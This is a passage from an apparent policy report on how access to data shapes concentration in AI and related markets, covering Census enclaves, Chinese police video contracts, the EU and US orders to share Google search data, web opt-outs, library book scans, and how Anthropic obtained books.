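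Users of satellite data can face the same obstacle even when the images are free. *Experts and end users discuss best practices and obstacles* reports on a workshop about low-cost air pollution sensors. Most participants said a lack of technical knowledge or computing capacity was the main barrier to combining satellite data with their own measurements. Scientists in wealthy countries still do most of the research that combines the two, even when it concerns poorer countries.

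### Confidential census records

The US Census Bureau holds detailed records on individuals and businesses, and the law forbids it to publish anything that would identify them. Economists who want to use the records have to work in a secure enclave, usually at a university. They first write a proposal showing that the project is feasible, benefits the bureau and puts nobody's privacy at risk. They then pass a background check and swear to keep the data confidential. Census staff monitor their work and review every result before it leaves the enclave.

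*How Does Data Access Shape Science?* (Nagaraj and Tranchero, 2023) uses the gradual spread of these enclaves, which grew to 31 between 1994 and 2019, as a natural experiment. It compares economists whose university gained an enclave with similar economists elsewhere, before and after the enclave opened. The comparison would mislead if the bureau had chosen universities where research was already growing quickly. But the bureau chose sites partly to spread enclaves across the country, and the chosen universities were not on a rising trend or hiring unusually fast.

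A new enclave raised local economists' use of the data by 116% to 118% of the sample average. Those who did empirical work also published about 18% more papers in top journals. Their output rose relative to that of theorists at the same university, who do not need such data, so a general improvement at the university is less likely to explain the result. The effect was strongest for economists with an enclave on their own campus.

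Economists who never entered an enclave also published more if they had colleagues who did, or if they cited papers based on the data. They moved towards similar topics and methods. A gated dataset can therefore help people without access, but in this case it helped those who already had some connection to the research.

Users were still a fairly select group. *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research* (Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero, 2026) covers 91,570 articles by US-based economists from 1991 to 2019, of which only 589 used the confidential data.

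| | 589 papers using the data | Other papers |
|---|---|---|
| An author had already published in a top-five journal | 59% | 38% |
| At least one author from a top-ten department | 42% | 35% |

About 350 of the 589 papers had an author with an earlier top-five publication. At the rate for other papers, about 220 would have. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for the number of authors, their seniority, the field and the year. The gap for top-ten departments was much smaller. Access seems to have depended more on an economist's publication record than on being in a top-ten department.

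These percentages do not prove that the restrictions kept other people out. Established economists may have more ideas that need such detailed data, or more co-authors who know how to use it. But other evidence suggests that the restrictions play a part. Nagaraj and Tranchero found that distance from an enclave discouraged economists at less prestigious institutions the most, and one administrator told them that an hour's commute was enough to stop someone from applying.

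Economists excluded from the data appear to be at a disadvantage. Papers that used it were 50% more likely to appear in a top-five journal than other papers by the same author. Because the comparison is between papers by the same author, the difference can't be explained by better economists using the data more often, but economists may save their best ideas for it.

The new enclaves changed where people could use the data but not the approval process. The experiment therefore provides evidence about rules on where data is processed, but little about what would happen if the bureau stopped screening applicants. Remote access, which the bureau began offering for some projects in 2019, could remove the problem of distance.

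A secure environment would also be harder to provide for training models than for economic research, because an economist can run a statistical analysis on modest equipment, while training a large model takes thousands of processors. The organisers would have to provide the processors or send the data to approved data centres. Providing processors free or cheaply could help small developers more than open access to the same data would, but requiring users to supply their own would favour developers that already had large, secure data centres.

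### Police data and Chinese facial recognition

Chinese police and other public security agencies hire private firms to analyse video from street cameras. The firms get access to video of enormous numbers of faces from different angles, and can use it, or software trained on it, to build products for shops and other commercial customers. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) tested whether this access helped the firms' commercial business.

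A public security contract brings a firm money, reputation and political contacts as well as data, so a simple comparison before and after a contract would exaggerate the effect of the data. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked only at firms that won these contracts. They called a contract data-rich if the number of modern surveillance cameras per resident in the area was above the median, and data-scarce if it was below.

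They then used a triple-difference design, which makes three comparisons:

1. They compared each firm's software releases before and after its first contract.
2. They compared this change with releases over the same months by firms at a different stage, to remove trends that affected the whole industry.
3. They compared the remaining change for firms with data-rich contracts with the change for firms with data-scarce ones. The difference is their estimate of what the additional data contributed.

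Three years after a data-scarce contract, a firm had released about 5.8 more commercial products than the industry trend alone would predict, compared with about 7.7 more after a data-rich contract. Beraja and colleagues attribute the difference of 1.9 products (95% confidence interval about 0.8 to 2.9) to the data. This difference equals 20.2% of what firms had produced before their contracts. Firms with data-rich contracts also released 2.9 more products for government customers, so they had not neglected those customers to serve commercial ones.

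The result depends on the two kinds of contract being alike in everything but data, but areas with many cameras might also be richer or more politically important. Beraja and colleagues allowed for local income, the value of the contract and the type of work. They also left out contracts in Beijing and Shanghai, and then contracts in a firm's home province, where it might have political connections. None of this changed the estimate much. After allowing for lasting differences between firms, they also found that the two groups had released software at similar rates before their contracts.

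The outcome is a count of registered products, so it does not measure their quality or sales. A neural network sorted the products by type of customer and was right only about 72% of the time. Still, the effect persisted when Beraja and colleagues counted only major releases, and they also found an increase in software for analysing video, which needs especially large amounts of data.

The firms that received the most data were already among the strongest.

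| | No government contract | Data-scarce security contract | Data-rich security contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 6,041 | 532 | 387 |
| Average year of founding | 2013.8 | 2010.0 | 2007.5 |
| Average capital | $5.1 million | $19.9 million | $35.3 million |

Beraja and colleagues also divided the contract winners by age, capital, funding and earlier output. The data increased software production by similar amounts in the stronger and weaker halves. This suggests that the weaker firms could use the data about as well as the stronger ones, and that the agencies' choice of contractors largely decided who gained. The comparison excludes the thousands of small firms that never won a contract, some of which might have lacked the staff to use so much video.

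Beraja and colleagues warn that giving data to selected firms could distort competition and discourage entry, but they did not measure market shares or the number of new firms. Their results show that selective access can benefit the firms that receive it, and the agencies happened to select older and richer firms. A public data bank that excluded the largest developers would give access to smaller ones instead. It would need explicit rules to exclude them, because choosing the most capable applicant tends to favour incumbents.

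This natural experiment is the closest to AI training, and the only one here that also tests how data affects what developers can build. But the police video had few private substitutes, whereas developers of general models can replace much of a missing text collection with other text, as the small effect of removing opted-out websites suggests. Facial recognition also needs much less compute than a frontier model, so a firm with $20 million in capital could turn new data into products. A similar gain for general models is most plausible where the shared material is hard to find elsewhere, such as recordings in a rarely published language, and where the developer can adapt an existing model.

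### When shared data draws everyone to the same place

The streetlight effect is the tendency to search where it is easiest to look. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows how accurate data can cause it even when people behave rationally.

An example of their model has five researchers and five possible projects. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth nothing, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15. The researchers choose projects in two rounds, and everyone sees the results of the first round before the second. Several researchers can choose the same project and each earn its full value.

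With no data, they each try a different project in the first round and then all move to the best one. They have a 67% chance of finding a project worth 15 and earn 14.6 each on average over the two rounds.

Now suppose that everyone knows from the start that one project is worth 6. A researcher who stays with it for both rounds earns 12. One who tries an unknown project first, and then moves to the better of the two, can expect to earn only 11.4. Everyone therefore stays with the known project, and nobody finds a project worth 15. Each researcher earns 12, which is less than they would have earned without the data.

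Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the idea in an online experiment with 180 people, who searched in groups of five for gems hidden behind mountains. Revealing a gem of medium value cut the groups' earnings by about 5% and their chance of finding the most valuable kind by 56%. Revealing a low-value gem made no clear difference, and revealing a high-value one raised earnings.

They found the same pattern in research on the genetic causes of disease. Before 2000, scientists had found a moderately promising gene for some diseases and only weak leads for others. The diseases with the better early lead were 16 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough later. On average, a moderately promising lead delayed the breakthrough by 2.8 years. For example, scientists linked Tangier disease to a plausible gene in 1982 and did not find the real cause, a different gene, until 1999. Gardner syndrome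 had no such lead, and scientists found its cause in 1991.

Diseases with a promising early lead might be harder to solve. Hoelzemann and colleagues addressed this possibility using human genes with a close equivalent in mice, which are cheaper to study and so tend to be examined first. Whether those genes turn out to be moderately promising for a particular disease is largely luck. Using only this variation, they reached the same conclusion.

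Competition weakens the effect. In one version of the gem experiment, no more than three people could profit from the same mountain, and revealing a medium-value gem no longer reduced earnings, although people still explored less. When only one person could profit, the effect disappeared. AI developers compete for customers, so a company that trains on the same text as its rivals has a reason to look for data they lack. Academic and non-profit developers, which often publish their work and build on one another's, may be more likely to use the same convenient corpus.

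The analogy is also loose because a corpus makes some kinds of training material much cheaper than others, rather than revealing which projects will pay off. Entrants might then build similar models from the free text and stop paying to digitise anything else, while incumbents with larger budgets add private data. In that case, a shared dataset would help entrants reach a basic standard but leave their models with the same gaps in knowledge.

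The Landsat research shows that shared data can also widen the range of research. After the images became easier to access, researchers studied more places and topics, probably because the satellites had photographed most of the world and newcomers could choose where to look. The genetic data, by contrast, pointed scientists towards a few candidates among more than 19,000 genes. A corpus that covers many languages and subjects is more like the satellite images, while a narrow collection of English books is more likely to leave its users with similar models.

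## Forced sharing of search data

The European Union and an American court have both ordered Google to share search data with its competitors, and economists have estimated how much a competitor would gain. Search offers evidence on all three steps from access terms to concentration: the orders determine who gets the data, logs from Microsoft's search engine Bing show how more data improves a product, and an experiment with users tests whether a better product attracts customers.

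Search data records what people typed, which results they saw and what they clicked. If most people skip the first result and click the third, the search engine can move the third up. Google handles about 90% of the world's web searches, so it collects far more clicks than anyone else.

### What Google's data would do for Bing

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues used Bing's internal logs to estimate the value of additional data. They measured how the click-through rate, or how often users click on the results, rose as people repeated queries that were new to Bing. Bing has no clicks to learn from the first time someone types a query, but as more people type it, Bing can learn which results they find useful.

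The click-through rate rose logarithmically with the number of searches in the data, so every tenfold increase adds the same number of percentage points. Extending this trend to the amount of data Google holds gives Bing a click-through rate of 24.8%, up from 23.5%.

Bing has about 11% of American desktop searches and Google has nearly all the rest, so pooling their data might give Bing roughly nine times its current amount. In that case, each tenfold increase in data adds about 1.4 points. A search engine with a hundredth of Bing's data would gain about 4 points from the same pool, three times Bing's gain. This is only an illustration, because the relationship between data and gains may differ for a small company with a weaker algorithm. But it suggests that an estimate for Bing understates what a much smaller engine could gain.

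Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work more speculative because it needs strong assumptions. One is that Bing would learn as much from clicks on Google's results as from clicks on its own, although the two engines show different pages. Common queries may also differ from rare ones, so some of the improvement might have other causes. And following new queries may miss broader benefits, such as learning from millions of searches that a particular website is unreliable.

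The researchers disclosed ties to both Microsoft and Google. Microsoft supplied the Bing logs, and three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research. A fourth, Matthew Gentzkow, had been a litigation consultant for Google and a member of a research network that Microsoft funded. These ties do not all favour the same conclusion, because Google benefits from a finding that data sharing achieves little, while Microsoft would be an obvious recipient of the data. But outsiders can't check the estimate without access to the logs.

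### Whether better results attract users

The experiment covered 2,354 American desktop users, 96% of whom mainly used Google. A browser extension recorded their searches for about two and a half months. When the researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine and helped them set it up, 1.2% switched to Bing. When they offered users $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58% switched, and a third of those kept using it after the payments ended. Many said Bing was better than they had expected.

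The extension reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results for some of the people paid to use Bing, to test how much quality matters. They noticed, and rated the results as less relevant. But Bing's share of this group fell by only about 3.4 percentage points, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect or a fall of 9 points.

Allcott and colleagues combined the two parts in a simulation and found that giving Google's data to Bing hardly changed either company's market share. This fits the earlier results, because if a drastic change in quality makes few users switch, a rise of 1.3 points in the click-through rate should make even fewer switch. The feedback between users and data that drives the tipping models also had little effect in the simulation. By contrast, removing users' inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs about quality raised Bing's share from 11% to 24%.

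Bing is an established engine with good results, so these findings may not apply to a company whose product is too poor for most people to consider. The experiment also left out phones, and the participants were richer and better educated than the average American adult. It was designed to test whether sharing data would quickly move users from Google to its nearest competitor, and its result is strongest on that question.

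### Evidence of larger returns

Klein and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about sharing. They kept a small search engine's algorithm fixed and varied how much data it had. With enough data, its results were about as good as Google's. Most of the difference between the engines came from less popular queries. Average results can hide this because popular queries make up much of the traffic, and even a small engine has plenty of clicks on them.

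Lei, Chen and Sen (2023), in *The Value of External Data for Digital Platforms*, studied what happened when a company lost access to a market leader's data. A Chinese technology company had launched search suggestions, the phrases that appear while a user is typing. An algorithm ranked the company's own suggestions together with others from the country's leading search engine. For 108 days, the company removed the leader's suggestions for users chosen at random from a group of more than 2.3 million.

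Clicks on suggestions fell by 4.6% on average. They fell for both popular and niche subjects, and fell most among heavy users. The drop was 8 to 9% in the first weeks but about 4% by the end. It also shrank among people who had never used the feature before, so users were not simply getting used to worse suggestions. Lei and colleagues think the company's own algorithm improved because it had to rely on its own data. If so, a short experiment would overstate the value of access, and a company that depends on a competitor's data may be slower to develop its own.

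The company was small compared with the market leader, but its browser app had more than 200 million monthly users. The experiment did not directly test sharing raw clicks, because the company received finished suggestions that already reflected the leader's algorithm.

The two studies draw different conclusions from fairly similar estimates. A rise from 23.5% to 24.8% is a relative improvement of about 5.5%, slightly more than the Chinese company lost. Lei and colleagues consider their effect economically meaningful, while Allcott and colleagues consider theirs small, partly because so few people change search engines over quality. For concentration of capability, the effect on quality matters more than the effect on market share.

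Lei and colleagues cite other studies with mixed findings. Chiou and Tucker found no change in clicks when Yahoo and Microsoft began keeping individual users' data for only 90 days. Yoganarasimhan found that data about individual users substantially improved personalised results. The value of search data evidently depends on which records a company receives and how much it already has.

### Google's first offer and the European order

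The Digital Markets Act is an EU law that places special duties on the largest online platforms. Since March 2024, its Article 6(11) has required Google to offer competing search engines access on fair terms to its ranking, query, click and view data, after anonymising users' personal data. Google started a licensing programme, but almost nobody used it. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google's filters removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries. If Klein and colleagues are right, small engines most need help with those rare queries.

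On 16 July 2026 the Commission adopted a decision that specifies how Google must comply. It imposes no fine and doesn't find that Google broke the law. PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* covers a separate decision from a week later, in case DMA.100193, that fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search results.

The next table compares the new terms with Google's earlier offer, as Rijo (2026) describes it in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*.

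| | Google's earlier offer | Commission's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots with search functions | Excluded | Admitted |
| Queries included | Those that at least 30 signed-in users had typed identically within 13 months | Those without rare terms or unusual length, from groups of at least 1,000 similar users |
| Age of the data | 4.5 months on average | As fresh as Google can technically make it, but at least seven days |
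| Location of users | Country | Small region |
| Basis of the price | Value of the data | Cost of sharing it |
| Longest period of access | Three years | Five years |

Recipients may use the data only to develop and improve their search services, for example to correct spelling, rank results or decide which websites to include in their index, the database of web pages that a search engine looks through. They may not use it for advertising profiles, to copy Google's results systematically or to train general-purpose AI models. They must also keep the data in a separate computing environment, where nobody can combine it with other datasets, and may not pass it on. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head*, the contracts also require that a recipient's model be checked before deployment to make sure it does not reproduce the data.

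The price covers Google's additional costs and a limited return on the capital it needs for sharing. Google may ask for a higher margin in exceptional cases, for example from a very large search engine, but never from small or medium-sized companies.

The time limits are meant to encourage recipients to build their own technology, which addresses the dependence that Lei and colleagues observed. They also make the arrangement very different from an open dataset such as Common Corpus, which a company can use indefinitely once it has downloaded it. A company that builds its product around Google's click data must be able to manage without that data after five years.

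### Who the thresholds exclude

An applicant must have averaged at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU over the past year. It must also have offered search there for the last two consecutive years or, if the company itself is less than two years old, have received more than €50 million in investment. Google's application page and the Commission's account give the same rule. The invented applicants below show how it works.

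| Applicant | Monthly EU users | Meets the size and history tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with three years of service in the EU | 60,000 | Yes |
| Start-up, 18 months old, with €60 million in investment | 80,000 | Yes |
| Start-up, 18 months old, with €10 million in investment | 80,000 | No |
| Four-year-old AI company that added search to its chatbot last year | 5 million | No |
| University group with an experimental search engine | 500 | No |

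The user threshold, about one EU resident in 9,000, is low for a service that is already running, but a company must still attract users before it can get the data that would help attract them. The investment test is harder for new companies. A start-up with little money has to survive for two years on its own data, while a well-funded competitor of the same age can apply as soon as it has enough users. The four-year-old company has to wait however much it has raised, because the investment route is open only to companies less than two years old.

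The Commission justifies these tests by saying that recipients will handle sensitive data, so they need either a record of doing so or the resources to do it properly. Wolters Kluwer objects that the tests will shut out technically excellent newcomers that lack capital. Both points have some force, but the independent audit already checks whether a company can protect the data. The investment test does little to keep out a careless company that has enough money to pass it.

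Companies that pass still face costs that do not depend on their size. They need an audit before they receive the data, another within six months and one every year after that. They also share Google's recurring common costs equally. Google does not have to finalise its prices until January 2027, but as a hypothetical example, if those common costs were €6 million a year and six companies took part, each would pay €1 million. That would be €20 per user for a company with 50,000 users and two cents per user for one with 50 million.

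Under the terms, a company with a popular search engine or chatbot and a two-year record can apply, even if it is one of the world's leading AI developers. The order is therefore more likely to reduce Google's advantage over other established companies than to help someone start a new one. It may even widen the gap between start-ups and those established companies.

Google also has some influence over who gets the data and how useful it is. It assesses applications, including whether a foreign state that poses a security risk controls the applicant. Wolters Kluwer argues that the low price gives Google little reason to want customers and a strong incentive to delay or degrade the data. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says* that the search company DuckDuckGo has asked who will check Google's figures on costs and filtering, when Google's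 competitors have to undergo external audits.

Click data is also of limited use to a company without an index. IO+'s *European search API staan fills gap left by Google and Microsoft* (2026) describes a service that the European search engines Qwant and Ecosia are building together. The service's index is still far from complete, and it lacks Google's information about what users want. The European order could help with the missing user information but leaves Google's index private.

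### The American remedy

The American order gives competitors more than the European one. In 2024 a federal court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to give "qualified competitors" some of the data in its index as well as data on how users interact with its results. Google must also supply them with search results, so that a newcomer can offer a search service while it builds its own index.

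To qualify, a company has to meet security standards, accept audits, show that it plans to invest and compete in search, and pose no risk to national security. The test depends mainly on the company's plans, so it has no equivalent of the European requirement for 50,000 users or two years of service, and it leaves more to the judgement of the officials who apply it. According to ITIF's *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Proposed Measures for Google Search Data* (2026), AI chatbots count as competitors under both systems.

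A more generous rule helps no one until it takes effect. *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (Koenig, 2026) reports that preparations for sharing the data and results were still unfinished at the end of October 2026, nearly a year after the final order. Google has appealed both the ruling and the remedy. The government has also appealed, and wants to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The appeals court will hear arguments in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

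The government's request fits the experimental evidence better than the data remedy does. Google pays to be the default search engine on browsers and phones, and Allcott and colleagues found that defaults keep people from ever trying Bing. In their simulation, making Bing the default everywhere raised its share by 39 percentage points but left users worse off by $73 each per year, because many strongly preferred Google. Making Bing the initial default and asking users to choose later reduced Google's share by 15 points and left users about as well off as before.

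### Google's privacy objection

Google also appealed against the European order in September 2026. Oliver Bethell, its senior director for competition, said that people ask Google about medical worries and close relationships, and that sharing such queries without adequate safeguards would do irreversible harm (Anews, *Google appeals against EU order to share data*, 2026). Search logs can expose people even when names are removed. In 2006 the internet company AOL released such logs, and journalists identified some users by reading their queries in sequence.

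The Commission replies that Google will not share anyone's account details or search history. Google must first remove names, internet addresses and exact times, and split up the records so that nobody can easily connect one person's queries. It must then delete queries that contain rare terms such as street addresses or passwords. Every user must also belong to a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language, up from 50 in an April draft. Wolters Kluwer notes that the final version still lets Google keep up to three related searches together, and that a unique query made up of common words can pass the filter.

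The European Commission acknowledges that these changes leave some risk, and relies on the contracts and audits to make it insignificant. Its rules protect the person who searches, but not the person whose name they type. European Law Blog's *Overlapping GDPR and DMA Competences to Assess Anonymisation* points out that a national data protection authority could decide that users remain identifiable even if everyone follows the Commission's rules. The law does not clearly settle whose view would then prevail.

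Google hired Woodway Assurance (2026), a privacy company, to test the method. Testers gathered public information about 98,501 people in six countries and tried to find their searches. They succeeded for about 93 people, or 0.094%, well below the 0.47% that Woodway Assurance had set as its limit for acceptable risk. But each match took only about three hours and cost €105, which would not deter a determined attacker.

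Woodway Assurance concluded that the data could count as anonymous if the Commission closed certain gaps, for example by specifying how reliably Google's software must detect names and email addresses. The test therefore supports Google's claim that the safeguards need improvement, but gives little support to the idea that sharing must be unsafe. DuckDuckGo, which markets itself on privacy and would benefit from the data, has called the Commission's method sound.

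Google has asked the EU's General Court to suspend the order while the case continues. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) explains that Google must show that it has a credible case, that there is a risk of serious and irreparable harm, and that the balance of interests favours a suspension. The court has refused the only earlier request to suspend duties under the Digital Markets Act, but Google may have a stronger argument, because nobody can recall data once competitors have it. As of late November, the January deadline still applied.

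Stronger anonymisation also makes the data less useful. Rare queries are the most likely to identify someone and probably the most valuable to a small search engine. The Bing estimate assumes Bing would get all of Google's data, so the filtered data should help it less than the estimate suggests.

### How far click data resembles a training corpus

Like text, click data is non-rival, and the first records help more than later ones. But most search queries are only a few words long, and the clicks mainly show which existing page answered them. A developer could not train a capable general model on these records alone.

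Click data also goes out of date faster than text. A search for a football team may call for a different page every week, so a single release of clicks would soon lose much of its value, and a search engine needs a continuing supply. A single release of text can have a lasting effect because most old books remain as useful for training as they were last year.

Click data is also harder to replace than text. A search engine can pay people to rate its results, but only an engine with very many users can observe what people choose for millions of unusual queries. If even this data improves Bing only slightly, one more text collection seems unlikely to change the competitive position of an AI developer that already has trillions of tokens.

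The ban on training general-purpose models also limits what can be learned about AI from the European order. A chatbot provider can use the data to improve the search system that finds current information for the chatbot's answers, but not to train the underlying model. The order could therefore make the market for AI assistants less concentrated without helping anyone build a stronger model.

Records of conversations with AI assistants would be closer to AI training data than search logs are, because developers can use people's questions and reactions to improve the model. Google now answers some searches with AI, so its search logs and its assistant's logs may overlap. The Knight Georgetown Institute (2026) asked the Commission to clarify how its April draft treated AI prompts and outputs. If competitors received those too, they would learn what people ask Google's AI and how it replies,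 but the ban would still stop them from training their own general models on them.

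## Which developers get which data today

A shared dataset helps a developer only if it contains material the developer could not already get. Google alone owns its search logs, but developers take text for general models from millions of websites, from publishers and libraries, and in several cases from pirate sites. Records of which developers obtained which data provide evidence on the first step, from access terms to who gets the data. Comparisons of developers with and without privileged data also provide evidence on the third step, from model ability to concentration, although those developers also differ in money and computing power.

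### The closing of the web

Website owners use robots.txt, a text file format from the 1990s, to tell crawlers what they may fetch. The file can name individual crawlers, so a newspaper can admit Google's search crawler and exclude OpenAI's training crawler. The file is only a request, and a crawler can ignore it.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited 14,000 websites that feed widely used training collections, including C4, which Google filtered from a 2019 copy of Common Crawl. In the year from 2023 to 2024, site owners closed about 5% of C4's tokens to AI crawlers, including about 28% of those from the most important and best-maintained sites. Terms of service, which most crawlers never check, restricted 45% of C4.

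Fan and colleagues' later figure of 8% is for a different collection, FineWeb-Edu in January 2025, and uses a different definition of blocking, so the two figures do not show a trend. Blocking has become easier since then. In July 2025 Cloudflare, whose services handle traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites, made blocking the default for new customers.

The legal force of an opt-out varies by region. *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI* (Castro, 2026), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours permissive rules, compares the United States and the EU. Respecting an opt-out is voluntary in the United States, where courts have generally treated a page without a password as open to crawlers, though developers may not break through a paywall. EU copyright law lets developers mine public text unless the owner opts out in a machine-readable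 form. Developers there also need a lawful reason to collect personal data, even from public pages. The AI Act extends the duty to respect opt-outs to foreign developers that sell general-purpose models in Europe, which narrows the difference between the regions.

Opt-outs also favour developers that crawled first. An American company that copied a newspaper's site in 2021 can keep training on that copy after the newspaper opts out, while one that starts crawling now can't copy the site if it obeys the opt-out. Old Common Crawl snapshots reduce this advantage for older articles but not for new ones. The loss from obeying opt-outs looks small so far, since the training experiments found little harm except in medicine.

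### What paid access would cost

Some website owners would rather charge AI crawlers than block them. The web's basic protocol has long included a code, 402, that means "payment required", and Castro reports that Cloudflare is testing ways for sites to send it to AI crawlers, which could then pay automatically. The tools are at an early stage, partly because a crawler identifies itself with a label that anyone can copy.

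Under a per-page charge, small developers would pay less in total but more relative to their spending on compute. The Chinchilla formula implies that a developer with a thousand times as much compute needs only about 44 times as much text. The next table assumes a price of a tenth of a cent per page, 1,000 tokens per page, and the same hardware prices as the estimate of $14 million for 10²⁵ FLOP.

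| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Cost of the compute | $14,000 | $14 million |
| Best amount of text | 320 billion tokens | 14 trillion tokens |
| Cost of the text if every page charged | $320,000 | $14 million |
| Cost of the text if 8% of pages charged | $26,000 | $1.1 million |

If every page carried a fee, text would cost the large developer as much as its compute, and the small developer 23 times as much as its compute. If only 8% of pages carried one, the small developer would still pay almost twice as much for text as for compute. It could avoid much of this cost by repeating free text, but a flat price per page would still burden developers with the least compute the most.

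Today's licences are mostly private contracts with large publishers and platforms. Google pays Reddit $60 million a year, one of the few prices that are public. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* valued OpenAI's agreement with the newspaper group News Corp at more than $250 million over five years, some of it in credits for OpenAI's services. A developer that wanted both sources at those prices would pay about $110 million a year, which a company with billions in revenue can afford but almost no start-up can. The payments may also cover the right to show current articles in a chatbot's answers, in which case they overstate what the text is worth for training alone.

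### The library books that Google scanned

Out-of-copyright books are the clearest case of access terms determining who gets data. Google scanned 4.5 million volumes from European libraries, mostly between 2008 and 2016. Anyone may lawfully use the text of these books, but contracts restrict the scans.

*Demonopolizing the European Public Domain* (Arends, de Bont and Rosenberg, 2024) analysed two library contracts with Google that had become public. The Dutch national library signed in 2010 and committed at least 160,000 volumes, and the British Library signed in 2011 and committed at least 250,000. Google paid for the scanning equipment and its own staff, while the libraries selected and prepared the books and stored their copies of the files.

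Google owns its copy of each scan and may use it in its services as it likes. The library may give its own copy to individual researchers for non-commercial work, but it needs Google's written permission for any commercial use and must prevent bulk downloading. Other libraries and universities can receive copies of public-domain books if Google consents, but they may not pass them on or build a service like Google's. These terms last 15 years from the day Google delivers each file.

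Under the EU's Open Data Directive of 2019, exclusive rights over digitised culture shall "in general" not exceed ten years, but a longer period is allowed if the parties review it in the eleventh year and every seven years after that. COMMUNIA's *How could the Digital Omnibus save Public Domain books from exclusive arrangements?* reports that no known agreement between a large commercial partner and a European library has kept to ten years, and that nobody has shown that any review took place. Some early agreements have no end date. COMMUNIA, which campaigns for the public domain, wants the EU to turn the guideline into a firm limit.

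The difference matters a lot for books scanned in the middle of the scanning period. A file that Google delivered in June 2013 stays restricted until June 2028 under a 15-year term, but a ten-year term would have ended in June 2023. Open Future's *European Books Data Commons* (2026) estimates that a ten-year limit would release at least 2 million volumes immediately. Another 0.5 to 1.5 million are already unrestricted, and 1 to 2 million come from scanning projects without Google. Together, these 3.5 to 5.5 million books would hold roughly 0.9 to 1.4 trillion tokens if they are as long as Harvard's. Most of the contracts are secret, so the estimate depends on what the libraries could disclose.

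Library staff told Arends and colleagues in 2024 that the clauses hardly troubled them, because companies rarely if ever asked to use the scans commercially. Most libraries intended to renew their contracts. Demand from AI developers may have grown since then, but the interviews suggest that the clauses were not the only obstacle, because a library must also be willing and able to supply the files.

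### How Anthropic got its books

A developer without library partners had to find books elsewhere. *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit that three authors brought in 2024, produced the most detailed public record of how one company did so. Much of that record appears in the *Order on Fair Use* (2025) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in January 2021. By the end of February, co-founder Ben Mann had downloaded Books3, a dataset of 196,640 pirated books. In June he downloaded at least five million more copies from the pirate site Library Genesis, and in July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million from another pirate site. Anthropic could have bought books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog". These downloads gave the company a library of more than seven million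 files, including some duplicates, before it released its first Claude model in March 2023.

The company later grew nervous about piracy. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's scanning project. Turvey asked major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. The team instead bought millions of printed books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

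Anthropic kept its book-scanning programme, "Project Panama", quiet. The aim was to scan every book in the world, according to an internal plan reported by the *Washington Post* and quoted in Price's *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions* (2026). Literary Hub describes a proposal for scanning companies to process 500,000 to two million books in six months. The exact number of books scanned is not public. Publishing reporter Jane Friedman suggests possibly a million or more English titles, a lower figure than the court's "millions" of copies. Anthropic put the cost at tens of millions of dollars, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz v. Anthropic parties fight over production of datasets spreadsheet* (2025).

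Internal documents help explain the expense. Open Future summarises an October 2024 planning document in which Anthropic rated books as its most valuable written data per token, above web pages, social media and research databases. The company had also found that books measurably improved its models. Friedman quotes a document in which it valued having every book above having a smaller set of acclaimed ones.

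Open Future considers these papers more credible than public statements because they guided budgets. They are good evidence of what Anthropic was willing to pay for. But "Data Acquisition Opportunity 2025" was presumably written to justify spending, and may overstate the benefits. The court also found that Anthropic could have trained its models without any books by paying more for writers, engineers and electricity. Books were the cheaper way to reach the same quality, but a developer with enough money could have done without them.

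In January 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026) made public the authors' claim that mathematics and science books improve a model's coding, along with a claim that fiction improves its prose. Anthropic's customers wanted good writing, so the company had a reason to value novels for a benefit that test scores like those in the Norwegian experiment would not measure.

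The second-hand market has limits, however. About 90% of the books that Anthropic bought this way were English-language fiction, the cheapest kind to buy in bulk. After several months, each order contained fewer new titles. Anthropic estimated that about 130 million different books exist and that libraries hold most of those it could not buy. Euronews (2026) reports that recycling plants pulped the scanned copies, so a later buyer would have to find others, even though any number of developers can use the same text.

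The next table compares four ways of getting a million books. The figures are based on assumed values of 300 pages per book and $25 a book for buying and scanning. At that price, two million books would cost $50 million, which fits the public descriptions.

| Route | Cost per book | Cost of a million books |
|---|---|---|
| Licence at HarperCollins's price | $5,000 | $5 billion |
| Settlement over pirated copies, at Anthropic's rate | $3,000 | $3 billion |
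| Buying and scanning used copies | About $25 | $25 million |
| Converting existing library scans to text | About €0.60 | €600,000 |

The last row uses Open Future's estimate of €0.002 per page for conversion with current open-source models. Only a few developers could afford the licences, while a well-funded start-up might be able to pay for the scanning. Almost any serious entrant could afford the conversion, but it would need a library to give it the scans. Access terms therefore matter most for older and rarer books, which used-book dealers cannot supply in bulk.

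### What the courts allow

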